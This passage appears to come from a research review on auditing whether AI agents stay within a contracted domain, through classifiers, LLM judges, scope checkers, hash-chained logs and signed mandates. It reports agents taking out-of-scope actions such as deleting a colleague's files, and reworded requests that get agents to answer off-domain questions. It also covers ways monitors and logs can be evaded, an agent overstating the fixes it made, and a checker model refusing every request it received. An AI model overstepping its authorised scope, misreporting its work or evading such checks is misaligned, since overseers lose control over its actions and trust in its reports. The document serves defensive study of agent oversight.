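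On the held-out synthetic pairs, the two classifiers caught 99% and 95% of off-topic requests, and 99% of their flags were correct. The better classifier's probabilities also matched the observed frequencies well, which makes a threshold such as 0.8 meaningful. But GPT-4o wrote both the training and test pairs. Chua and colleagues also tried three outside collections of harmful requests, which should all count as off topic for a specialised chatbot. The classifier that caught 99% of the synthetic cases caught between 74% and 83% of these. They also point out that "off topic" means little if the instructions are as open as "chat about anything".

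*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compares trained classifiers with the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 on CLINC150, a collection of short requests to a virtual assistant. CLINC150 has 150 kinds of in-scope request, such as asking for a bank balance, and 1,000 of its 5,500 test requests fit none of them. The simplest system used TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives rare ones more weight. Another was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model trained on labelled examples. Claude received only the list of request types.

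| System | Out-of-scope requests caught | In-scope requests labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with a simple classifier | 36.4% | 90.7% |
| RoBERTa | 58.1% | 96.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.6% | 89.2% |

The reported scores imply that Claude also wrongly flagged more in-scope requests, about 160 of the 4,500, compared with about 10 for RoBERTa. Some of the gap in detection may therefore come from how readily each system flagged requests. Rodrigues and Vas did not test whether a different threshold would have narrowed the gap.

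Their other experiment is more relevant to contracts. They split the 150 request types into two imaginary apps and trained RoBERTa on the first. It labelled 96.8% of that app's requests correctly but none of the second app's, because it could only output labels it had learned. Claude, which was given the relevant app's list of request types each time, scored about 94% on both. Every new contract is like a new app, so a classifier with fixed labels would need new training data each time. Claude took about a second per request, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for RoBERTa, but that is usually fast enough for an offline check.

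### Can the agent's own model enforce the boundary?

A language model that can recognise out-of-scope requests may still fail to refuse some of them when it acts as the agent. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested refusal in *OffTopicEval*, using written policies for 21 specialised agents, including one that books medical appointments. The out-of-domain requests were 3,351 factual exam questions, asked first plainly and then after another model had reworded them to look like part of the agent's job. For instance, an appointment agent refused to convert 8 and 2/4 into an improper fraction, but did so when the request presented the number as a transaction in a compliance audit.

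Three large open-weight models, Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B, failed to refuse an average of 12% of the plain questions and 83% of the reworded ones. The 83% is the average of their individual results. The paper's introduction gives 70.72%, which is the increase from the plain questions to the reworded ones. The best commercial models did much better on the reworded questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99.2% and Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95.2%, though GPT-5 refused only 63.4%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current agents.

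When reminded to return to its original instructions, Llama-3.3 refused 85% of reworded questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of legitimate requests. But the same reminder cut Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of legitimate requests from 97% to 57%. Lei and colleagues also found that one lapse could lead to others. After Llama-3.3, acting as a human-resources agent, answered a single reworded question, its refusals of plain questions fell from 99.6% to 53.0%. A separate judge that reads each text afresh would not be affected by an earlier lapse.

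### A language model that reads the specification

Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe a system that Uber runs to keep customer-facing agents within their intended functions. They considered embeddings, a trained classifier, a language-model judge, and a hybrid that sends only unclear cases to the judge. They chose the judge because embeddings needed a new set of examples for every agent, and the trained classifier did worse on agents it hadn't seen. The judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads a list of what the agent may do and returns a single decision to allow or block. It has no numerical threshold, so engineers move the boundary by rewording the list.

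To test it, Pal and colleagues built PAGE, a set of 2,180 labelled messages for four agents that handle office work, Slack, banking and travel. The messages include users' requests and agents' replies. Some of the hardest out-of-domain cases are legitimate requests sent to the wrong agent, such as a hotel booking sent to the banking agent.

| What the judge receives | Out-of-domain messages caught | Legitimate messages blocked |
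|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| A list of what is permitted | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| The same list after revision | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Only a list of what is prohibited | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| The revised list plus the prohibitions | 96.8% | 8.2% |

The list of prohibitions did badly because it mostly described attacks, and nobody can list every harmless request that is someone else's job. This result supports including the catch-all sixth line in the accounts-payable specification.

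The judge would probably score below 93.5% with an ordinary contract. Pal and colleagues revised the list after studying the judge's mistakes on the benchmark, although they also report a validation on held-out data. They based the labels on the same lists that the judge used, so the test measures how well the judge applied a list, not whether the list expressed what the company wanted. The judge also reads only requests and final replies, so it would miss the accounts-payable agent's edit to the supplier register if the final memo looked normal.

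PAGE also contains 180 mixed messages, which combine a permitted request with something outside the agent's function. The judge blocked 92.2% of them. Its false-alarm rate stays at 3.6% if mixed messages should be blocked, but rises to 17.1% if the permitted part makes them acceptable. The parties to the accounts-payable contract therefore need to decide in advance whether one stray sentence puts a memo outside the domain.

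A judge can also return a grade. Tirupathi, Salwala and colleagues' *GAF-Guard* (2025), a framework from IBM, uses a language model to grade each prompt's relevance from 0 to 10. Grades of 0 to 2 mean "out of context", 3 to 6 "probably in context", and 7 to 10 "definitely in context". This method was 86% accurate on synthetic prompts about software development. When the researchers instead asked a model whether each prompt was relevant, it labelled them all relevant, so a judge's usefulness can depend on how the question is worded.

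GAF-Guard compares a rolling average of the grades with a threshold that the user sets. An average is a reasonable way to notice that people have gradually started using a chatbot for something else, but it can hide a single violation. Nine memos graded 9 and one graded 0 average 8.1, which is well inside the top band. A domain check should grade and report each memo separately.

### Judging actions in context

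Whether an action belongs to the job often depends on what the client asked for and what the agent did earlier. In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this context a judge needs. Five penetration testers, who are paid to find weaknesses in systems by attacking them, labelled 4,897 tool calls from 100 runs on the team's ScopeBench scenarios. By majority vote, 7.7% of the calls were out of scope. Eight language models then judged each call, using only information available before it ran.

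When the judges received a general security policy but not the client's request, seven of the eight caught almost no violations, and the median detection rate was 0.5%. Adding the request raised detection to between 60% and 94%. In accounts payable, leaving out the request would be like giving the judge the company's code of conduct but not the contract.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, had the best overall score when it read the full transcript. It caught 86% of violations, and 53% of its flags were correct. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 94% from the request alone, but only 39% of its flags were correct. More context sometimes lowered the detection rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 81% of violations from the request alone but 43% when it also received the earlier tool calls, although fewer of its flags were then wrong.

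The human experts also disagreed with one another on 11.9% of the calls, and on many of these a forced yes or no would hide a real ambiguity. Caldwell and colleagues scored each expert against the majority of the others. The experts' average F1, a score that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.78. GLM-5.2 had an F1 of 0.66.

These results date from June 2026 and cover one kind of work, and newer models may do better. An offline judge could also use what happened after each call. But the experiment did not test whether text planted in a tool's output could mislead a judge, so giving a judge more of the transcript may add a risk that the scores don't measure.

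### When the specification is the problem

A judge cannot apply a limit it hasn't been given. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, studied Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, three coding agents that use a language model to approve or block proposed actions. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, and the checker approved the agent's proposal to delete a colleague's files. According to the benchmark's answer key, only the user's own files were in scope, but the request didn't include that limit.

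Of the 143 out-of-scope actions that the agents proposed, 132 likewise broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor any earlier tool output. Yang and colleagues then added a short scope statement to each request. One statement let the agent delete only files in the "dev" environment that belonged to the user "alex" and to the "auth" component. In the first experiment with these statements, the checkers judged the same recorded actions again. In the second, the agents redid all 128 operations tasks from the beginning.

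| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded out-of-scope actions approved, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| The same actions approved, with scope statement | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| Authorised actions blocked, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
| Authorised actions blocked, with scope statement | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Tasks ending with out-of-scope changes, original request | 13 of 128 | 54 of 128 | 24 of 128 |
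| Tasks ending with out-of-scope changes, with scope statement | 0 of 128 | 0 of 128 | 0 of 128 |

No agent proposed an out-of-scope action in the reruns, so the zeros in the last row don't show that the checkers had become reliable. Their miss rates come only from the recorded actions, where they still approved between 8% and 26% of the out-of-scope ones. A company that saw only the clean reruns could easily credit the checker for the agent's good behaviour.

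Yang and colleagues also derived the scope statements from the benchmark's answer key, which made them complete and correct. They did not test partial or mistaken statements, although real clients will forget things, and they did not include attackers.

Some of the remaining misses occurred because the models lacked evidence. A command to cancel a computing job may contain only the job's number, while the job's owner appears in the output of an earlier query. When a range of models had the scope statements but not those outputs, they missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations. Adding the outputs reduced this to 4%. Without the scope statements, extra information of this kind did not reduce misses overall.

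Other misses occurred because Codex's checker rates both how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with scope statements, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of these, nearly always commenting that the effect was small or reversible. Approving them is wrong for a domain check, because a small, reversible action can still be outside the job, though weighing risk in this way may be sensible when deciding whether to interrupt a user.

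A stronger judge can also seem better than it is. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's usual checker with Claude Opus 5.5, misses on the original requests fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24. But Opus 5.5 refused all 197 requests that reached the checker's second, more careful stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. Wrongly blocked actions in another set of tasks rose from 23 to 134 of 224. An offline check should record a judge's refusal as indeterminate.

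### A role score that any computer can calculate

*ATC* (Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, 2026) takes a more geometric approach. Its method, Agent Trajectory Control, measures "role drift" in teams of agents with separate roles, such as planning, retrieving documents or verifying results. Role drift happens when, for example, a verifier starts making plans.

An encoder turns each message and its context into a vector z. Descriptions and examples of each role supply a set of reference vectors, and every combination of these vectors belongs to that role's subspace. Let Pz be the point in the agent's own subspace that is closest to z, and Qz the closest point in the space spanned by all the other roles. The two geometric scores are

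D_out = ‖z − Pz‖²

D_leak = ‖Qz‖²

The first measures how much of the message lies outside the agent's own role, and the second how much lies within the other roles. The full score is

E = D_out + D_leak + 0.5 D_ling + 0.75 D_logic

D_ling adds up a classifier's confidence that the message contains acts the role is not allowed to perform, such as delegating work. D_logic counts breaches of explicit lists of required and prohibited behaviour.

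Suppose vectors have two dimensions, with verification along the first and planning along the second. A verifier's message at (1, 0) scores zero on both geometric terms. For a message at (0.8, 0.6), the closest point in the verifier's subspace is (0.8, 0), so D_out is 0.6² = 0.36. The closest point in the planner's subspace is (0, 0.6), so D_leak is also 0.36. With no other breaches, E is 0.72.

As with any scored check, the calculation always ends, but whether 0.72 breaches a contract depends on whether the encoder places planning and verification in different directions, and on where someone sets the cut-off. Maliha and colleagues offer some evidence that the score is linked to drift. In their pilot, messages they had labelled as drifted averaged 1.47, while stable ones averaged 0.36. But these averages don't show how much the two groups overlap, so they give no rate of misses or false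 alarms.

Agent Trajectory Control also rewrites messages to bring them back into role. In the hardest setting, with twelve agents, its average score was 0.11, compared with 0.29 for the best rival method. This is weak evidence that the agents kept to their roles, because the rewrites are designed to reduce the geometric terms of that same score. A separate automated judge provides better evidence. It found 93.5% of messages consistent with their roles, compared with 78.2% for the rival. But Maliha and colleagues acknowledge that automated judging may introduce bias, and that a message can be consistent with its role and still be factually wrong. To use such a score on memos, the accounts-payable office would have to measure its error rate on memos that people had labelled.

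### Separate verdicts for rules and judgements

The practical solution is Song's split, which uses explicit rules wherever the log has a suitable field and a judge only for the memos' topic. The judge's task is easier if the parties give it the invoice as well as the memo and state how it should treat corrections, comparisons with earlier invoices and stray sentences.

The judge also needs an indeterminate band. If it returns a probability p that a memo is out of domain, the check can use two thresholds, a < b:

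- In domain if p ≤ a.
- Out of domain if p ≥ b.
- Indeterminate if p lies between them.

The office can set both thresholds using memos that people have labelled. The lower threshold, a, should be low enough that few bad memos fall below it, and the upper threshold, b, high enough that few good ones exceed it. A wider band between them means fewer wrong verdicts but more memos for someone to read. If the judge returns only labels, the office can run several models and treat disagreement as indeterminate, although Rhodes's results on sorting rules show that models can agree and still be wrong.

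The verdict on the rules and the verdict on the memos should appear separately. Suppose the agent writes 400 memos in a month, all about their invoices. With a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, as in the best-balanced version of Persona Guardrail, the judge would flag about 14. Since a single out-of-domain event puts the whole trace out of domain, a combined verdict would be "out of domain" almost every month, even if every payment was in order. With separate verdicts, the head of finance can see that the agent broke no explicit rule and that 14 memos need review.

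The two verdicts also rest on different evidence. Anyone with the log can confirm a breach of the 5,000-euro cap by repeating the addition. The verdict on the memos needs to include the judge model's name and version, its full instructions and both thresholds, and even then a second run may give a different answer.

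## What lets an outsider audit the verdict?

If the company deletes two entries from the six-event log in the worked example, the second draft of 4,000 euros for invoice 2050 and the draft to the supplier whose lookup had timed out, the check on the remaining four entries returns "in domain". An outside accountant will get the same verdict as the company every time they run the check, even though the log is false.

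A verdict is reproducible if the same inputs always give the same answer. To audit it, an outsider also needs grounds for believing the inputs, which means having:

- the full trace of the job
- the version of the domain specification that was in force when the agent acted
- the checker's code, including the extraction step
- proof that nobody has altered any of these since
- the name of a person or organisation responsible for the job.

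The version matters because specifications change. If the head of finance raises the cap from 5,000 to 10,000 euros in June, a check that applies the new cap to May's log will clear the 8,000 euros drafted for invoice 2050.

### Five conditions for an audit

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, derive a similar list from the result that an audit should produce. They write this result as

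V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action, c its context, ν the verdict (comply or violate), r whoever was responsible, and σ the guarantee that protects the record. Each part depends on a different property of the agent system.

| Property | Auditor's question | How it could fail in accounts payable |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a draft payment but not its amount |
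| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits an earlier draft that a monitor blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | The log shows supplier lookups but not their results |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent but not the person who assigned the job |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | An administrator can edit old entries |

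The framework takes the policy as given, so an auditor still has to obtain the right version of the specification and the checker's code.

Nian and colleagues use two metrics for each property. For action recoverability, these are coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity, the share of required fields preserved for each logged action. A log that contains all 200 of a month's drafts, but only two of the four required fields for each, would score 100% on coverage and 50% on fidelity.

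Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field, and no entry that could help decide the rule contains that field, no verdict on the rule is possible, however many events the log holds. For example, ten thousand supplier lookups without their results would leave the payee rule indeterminate. They call such a rule "undecidable from the record", though logging the field is enough to make it decidable.

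Nian and colleagues' measurements come from three tools that members of the group built. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 44% of them critical. Most findings (64%) concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. The group argues that projects with such basic flaws are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the scan did not measure the records, and a program with a security flaw can still keep a complete log.

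Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, is more directly relevant. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The interception step, which also produced a signed log entry, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. A language model usually takes at least a second to respond, so the added delay is a weak reason not to keep such a log.

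The third tool is for when the logs are gone. It hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, which lets an auditor with the right key identify which agent wrote each part of a text. In teams of four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution fell to between 21% and 25%. This was better than the alternative methods, which reached at most 4%, but still too low to support a decision about which agent was to blame.

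No paper in the group has yet reported a complete audit of one deployed system, from log to verdict, or given guidance on how high each metric needs to be.

### How a hash chain exposes an altered entry

*Auditable Agents* ranks log protection on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint under SHA-256, the hash function most of these systems use.

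Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, uses a hash chain to protect the log of an agent's tool calls. Each entry's fingerprint is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

where H is the hash function, rᵢ is the content of entry i, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's fingerprint, and ‖ means that one follows the other. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every entry up to that point.

Suppose a log has three entries, and someone changes the amount in entry 2 from 4,000 to 1,000 euros so that the total for invoice 2050 falls to the permitted 5,000. The table uses invented four-character fingerprints in place of real ones, which have 64 characters.

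| Entry | Original content | Stored fingerprint | Recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up supplier 131: found | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 2 | Draft 4,000 euros for invoice 2050 | a81c | 5d20 |
| 3 | Draft 4,000 euros for invoice 2050 | 62b4 | e977 |

An auditor recomputes each log entry's fingerprint in order. Entry 1 matches, but entry 2 now gives 5d20 where the log has a81c, so someone has altered that entry. If the forger also replaces a81c with 5d20, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because its fingerprint depends on entry 2's.

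The forger can also replace 62b4 with e977. The whole chain is then consistent, so an auditor who has only the log will find nothing wrong. A hash chain therefore offers little protection against a company that controls its own log, unless someone outside the company holds a copy of the final fingerprint. An accountant who received 62b4 at the end of May would see that the log now ends in e977 instead.

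Mandato gets this outside copy from a timestamping service, which periodically signs a fingerprint covering a batch of entries. Only the service holds the private key needed to sign, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Under eIDAS, the EU's rules on electronic signatures, courts presume that data with a "qualified" timestamp is intact, so the burden of proof falls on whoever disputes it.

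### Signed mandates

A hash chain shows that a log is unaltered, but not what the agent was allowed to do at the time. Mandato records those permissions in a mandate, a signed document modelled on the civil-law contract by which one person acts for another. The accounts-payable agent's mandate would work as follows.

1. The head of finance signs a mandate. It identifies the head of finance and the agent, lists the permitted tools with limits on their arguments, and gives a period of validity. It also states whether the agent may delegate work to other agents, which can never receive wider powers than its own.
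2. The agent calls a tool. The call goes to a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, and the tools accept connections from nothing else.
3. The proxy checks the signature, the dates, the tool, the arguments and any quotas. It then permits the call, asks a person to confirm it, or denies it. No language model takes part in this decision.
4. The proxy adds an entry to the chain with the time, the call, the exact version of the mandate, the decision and the result of each test.

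An auditor can then see who approved the limits and which version applied to each call. If the head of finance later approves a payment that the proxy had denied, the approval becomes a new entry and the denial stays in the log.

Racioppi deliberately keeps the language for limits small so that each test is quick and easy to explain. The language includes fixed lists, numerical ranges and totals over the mandate's period of validity. The first three lines of the accounts-payable specification mostly fit, although the cap would need a separate total for each invoice. The fourth line is harder because a fixed list in a signed document can't be updated when the supplier register changes.

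Mandato is still under construction, so it has no measurements yet. An operator could suppress log entries before the next timestamp, as Racioppi acknowledges, so his claim that an auditor can verify the log's completeness without trusting the operator is too strong. With hourly timestamps, a dishonest company would have up to an hour to remove a bad payment and rebuild the chain. More frequent timestamps would shorten this period, and having a second party sign each entry could eliminate it.

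No chain can reveal an event that never entered the log, so evidence of missing events has to come from somewhere else.

In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) have the user, the agent and each outside service keep separate records, linked by a shared identifier. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Separate records would show where the request changed, and so who owes the refund. They accept that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude.

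### Can two machines reach the same verdict?

An auditor with a trustworthy record should be able to recompute the verdict on another machine and compare the results. Bernstein, a program that runs AI agents unattended, does this with "intent capsules". According to Bernstein's *Intent capsules*, when a person approves a plan, the program turns it into a capsule, which is a fixed list of limits. The capsule contains a fingerprint of the approved goal, the permitted classes of action (such as reading files), the files the agent may change, permitted outside communication, a reference to the approved budget and an expiry date.

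While the agent works, Bernstein records its actions in a journal. A fixed table assigns each action to a class, without any language model, and the checker notes every step whose class or outside communication the capsule doesn't permit. It then computes a fingerprint, the verdict digest, from the capsule's fingerprint, the policy mode (warn or block) and the list of these divergences. Anyone with the journal and the capsule can verify the result offline:

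1. Recompute the capsule's fingerprint and compare it with the one in the audit log.
2. Verify the audit log's own chain.
3. Verify the journal's chain, which exposes altered or reordered steps.
4. Recompute the verdict and its digest.

If two machines get different digests, they used different inputs or programs. But matching digests don't prove that the journals were the same. Any two journals without divergences give the same digest under the same capsule, because the list of divergences is empty for both. The digest also doesn't cover the table that assigns actions to classes. An auditor should therefore record the journal's final fingerprint and the table's version alongside the digest.

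The company could also rebuild the audit log's chain with its own key, because the chain uses an HMAC, a fingerprint that requires the same secret key to create and to check. To rule this out, the accountant again needs an outside copy of the final fingerprint, or a public-key signature from someone independent of the company.

An auditor may write a new checker instead of trusting the company's, but separately written programs often disagree over small details. For example, one program might include an empty field when it computes a fingerprint, while another leaves it out. *Agent Accountability Conformance* (Mih, 2026) reports a trial in which two independently written programs agreed on fewer than half of the shared test cases. It proposes that every format come with fixed test cases, including defective records that a checker must refuse. The tests should also be run on a version of the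 checker with one condition removed, because if that version still passes, the tests never exercised the condition.

### When a language model gives the verdict

Verdicts on the memos are much harder to recompute exactly, because a language model has to judge each memo's topic. The model may answer differently on a rerun for three main reasons.

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually picks a word at random according to these probabilities. If "in domain" has a probability of 55% and "out of domain" 45%, repeated runs will often give different verdicts.

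Rounding can change a model's answer even if the software always picks the most probable word. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right and gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 101, because 100.8 rounds up. In a large model, the order can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is handling. When two words are almost equally probable, the difference in rounding can change which one the software picks.

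**Updates.** A provider may replace the model while keeping its name.

Pinning the weights, or using a fixed copy of the model's parameters, prevents updates from changing the model. Always choosing the most probable word makes word choice non-random. Rounding differences disappear only if the auditor also uses the same software and hardware and performs additions in the same order. An outside auditor can usually meet all these conditions only with an open-weight model or the provider's help.

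A simpler solution is to store the judge's answers. Under Mih's rules, a verifier may not consult a model while it runs and can use a model's output only as stored data. Suppose the judge gave a memo a 35% probability of being out of domain, and the office's thresholds are 20% and 70%. Anyone can confirm from the stored 35% that the verdict should be "indeterminate". But this doesn't prove that the model gave that answer, or that the company didn't ask five times and keep the answer it liked best. Proving both would require independent software to log and sign every call to the judge.

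Neither method makes the judgement correct. If a pinned model assigns a memo full of staff salaries a 2% probability of being out of domain, it will do so on every machine, so repeating the run adds no evidence that the judgement is right.

This is another reason to use explicit rules wherever they are sufficient. In *From Prompts to Contracts*, Ahn and Kim (2026) rebuilt an agent that writes investment briefings so that code, rather than the prompt, controlled which sources and claims it could use. The checks in code held in all 270 runs with three models. When the same rules appeared only in the prompt, some forbidden investment recommendations reached readers.

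### Does an explicit contract make work easier to review?

Schmalbach (2026), in *Software Delegation Contracts*, tested whether an explicit contract helps a reviewer as well as the agent. Coding agents attempted ten small tasks in a program of about 600 lines, such as fixing a bug or adding a missing test. Some agents received an ordinary request like one from a colleague, while others received a contract stating the objective, the permitted files and commands, the acceptance criteria and the evidence they had to return. The experiment included 64 runs with two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Three reviewers scored each run without knowing which instructions the agent had received.

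| Measure | Ordinary request | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency of evidence (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 4.73 |
| Ambiguity (1 to 5, lower is better) | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Reports that list changed files with reasons | 7% | 93% |
| Reports that state known limitations | 0% | 80% |
| Average tokens per run | 20,087 | 22,690 |
| Average time per run | 32.7 seconds | 45.2 seconds |

The evidence score rose in 22 of the 30 matched pairs and fell in none. No agent in these pairs wrote a section on remaining risks, but all four agents in a small extra trial wrote one when a template required it. This suggests that a client who wants a particular kind of evidence should ask for it explicitly.

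The experiment can't show whether contracts keep agents within their domain. All 64 runs passed the hidden tests and stayed within the permitted files, so neither result could improve. Schmalbach also changed several things at once, and the better scores may have come entirely from the request for evidence rather than the explicit limits.

The reviewers were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the language model that had done much of the work under review. They may have favoured reports in a style similar to their own, and the contract reports were easy to recognise by their structure. People might benefit less from the longer reports, or more. One reviewer confused details from two tasks. Taking the median of the three scores removed the effect of that error, but it can't correct a mistake that all three copies share.

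The reports were not always accurate. One agent claimed to have repaired four failing tests when only two had failed. Two of the three reviewers noticed, because they also had the test results and the code. In an audit, a good report is most useful for showing what to look for in the trace.

### What the law and draft standards require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and major modifications, and support monitoring after the system goes on sale.

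These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive fields, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. An agent that only processes invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

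Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains, signatures or outside verification. Racioppi argues that its decisive requirement is that companies can show their logs are complete and unaltered, but the article's wording doesn't go that far. Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces in a crowd. Logs from these systems must record which database each input was checked against. A similar rule for accounts payable would require the agent's log to identify the supplier register the agent used.

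The Act ties the required level of traceability to a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, marketing and technical documents. This resembles a domain specification, but it covers a whole product, while a contract covers one job. If a company buys a general office assistant and contracts it to handle accounts payable, opening the payroll folder might fit the product's intended purpose and still break the contract.

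Technical standards for agents' logs are at an early stage. Several proposals are internet drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops the internet's technical standards. They have no official standing and expire after six months unless someone renews them. Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft, last revised in September 2026, proposes four types of record:

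- Interaction records contain requests and approvals, such as the head of finance's instructions.
- Action records contain what the agent did, as seen by the service it used.
- Delegation records show who passed which powers to whom.
- Authorization transition records show changes in permissions, such as a higher payment cap, so an auditor can reconstruct the limits at any moment.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a more detailed format with 11 mandatory fields, a hash chain and optional signatures. To protect privacy, the entry for a tool call has to include only a fingerprint of the call's arguments. An auditor could not read a payment's amount from such an entry, so the verdict on the 5,000-euro cap would be indeterminate unless the company also kept the arguments. The auditor could then check the arguments the company produced against the fingerprint. The March version of the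 draft also wrongly says that Article 12 requires logs to conform to recognised standards.

In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a meeting to set up a working group on such standards, but the IETF declined in July. For now, clients who want auditable logs have to specify the fields, timestamps and outside copy of the fingerprint in their own contracts.

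## What can held-out and adversarial tests show about the check?

A proof can show that the code for the 5,000-euro cap adds up the drafts correctly, but it can't show that the head of finance wanted a cap per invoice rather than per supplier, that extraction turns every log entry into the right event, or that the judge recognises an off-topic memo. Someone has to test these by running the check on cases whose right answers are known.

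Tuan and Sanyal (2026) give an example in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* of an agent at a Vietnamese bank that screened new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. The agent missed two matches because a conversion rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A proof that the comparison code was correct would not have revealed the error, since the code was comparing the wrong names.

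A test should therefore start from the raw log and run every step. In Claude Code's "auto mode", for example, a language model classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions, but edits to files inside the project skip it, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Yang and colleagues report that an earlier stress test by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found many state-changing actions that never reached the classifier. A miss rate for the classifier alone leaves out all of these actions.

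### Who labels the cases

People who can say what the contract meant should label the cases before seeing the check's verdicts. In accounts payable, these could be the head of finance and a senior clerk, each labelling every case independently. When they disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, or the contract may have a gap. They can correct a mistake, but a gap requires a new clause or the label "indeterminate". Settling the disagreement by majority vote would hide the gap and count the check as wrong whenever its verdict matched a reasonable minority's.

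*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 880 cases, labelled in several layers, that tests whether software detects when an agent's stored instructions have gone out of date. One language model proposed most of the real changes, a model from another developer judged them, and the researchers settled disputes with evidence from software registries. People then audited a random 20% of the benchmark (176 cases) and corrected 14 cases, but didn't change any labels. Memos would probably produce more disputes, because a registry can't be used to settle what a memo is about.

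Test sets can also contain mistakes. An audit of *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of whether agents respect authorisation, found that 22 of its 142 tasks lacked harm checks in the version where the agent was authorised.

Tired labellers are another risk. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands, one of which was clearly dangerous. They caught it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic sells the automated alternative to human approval, and approving commands during other work differs from labelling. Still, an office that asks one clerk to label 1,000 memos in an afternoon should include some obvious cases to check whether the clerk is still paying attention.

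### How tuning spoils a held-out set

If an engineer looks at the mistakes on a held-out set, changes the judge's instructions and tests the judge on the same set again, the engineer has used that set to build the check.

This can happen even if nobody reads the individual cases. Suppose an engineer tries 100 versions of a judge, each with a true miss rate of 10%, on the same 50 out-of-domain memos. Each version has a 0.5% chance of catching all 50 (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). But if the versions make their mistakes independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the 100 gets a perfect score. The engineer would keep that version, even though it still misses 10% of out-of-domain memos.

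Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised, and the full classifier missed 17% of them. Anthropic's engineers also used this set to tune the first stage of the classifier and to decide what information it should receive, so the true miss rate could well be higher. The sample is also so small that, even without any tuning, about nine misses in 52 would be compatible with a rate from roughly 9% to 30%.

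In a later exercise, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks on auto mode, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. Apollo then tested the classifier on other attacks that Anthropic never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so the improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks. The headline result, a fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7%, is weaker evidence of this because it combines the unseen attacks with the ones Anthropic had worked on.

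### How far a clean result goes

Suppose the check flags all 300 out-of-domain cases in a held-out test. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 300, the bound is about 1%. One miss would raise it to about 1.6%, and a bound of 0.1% would require about 3,000 cases without a miss.

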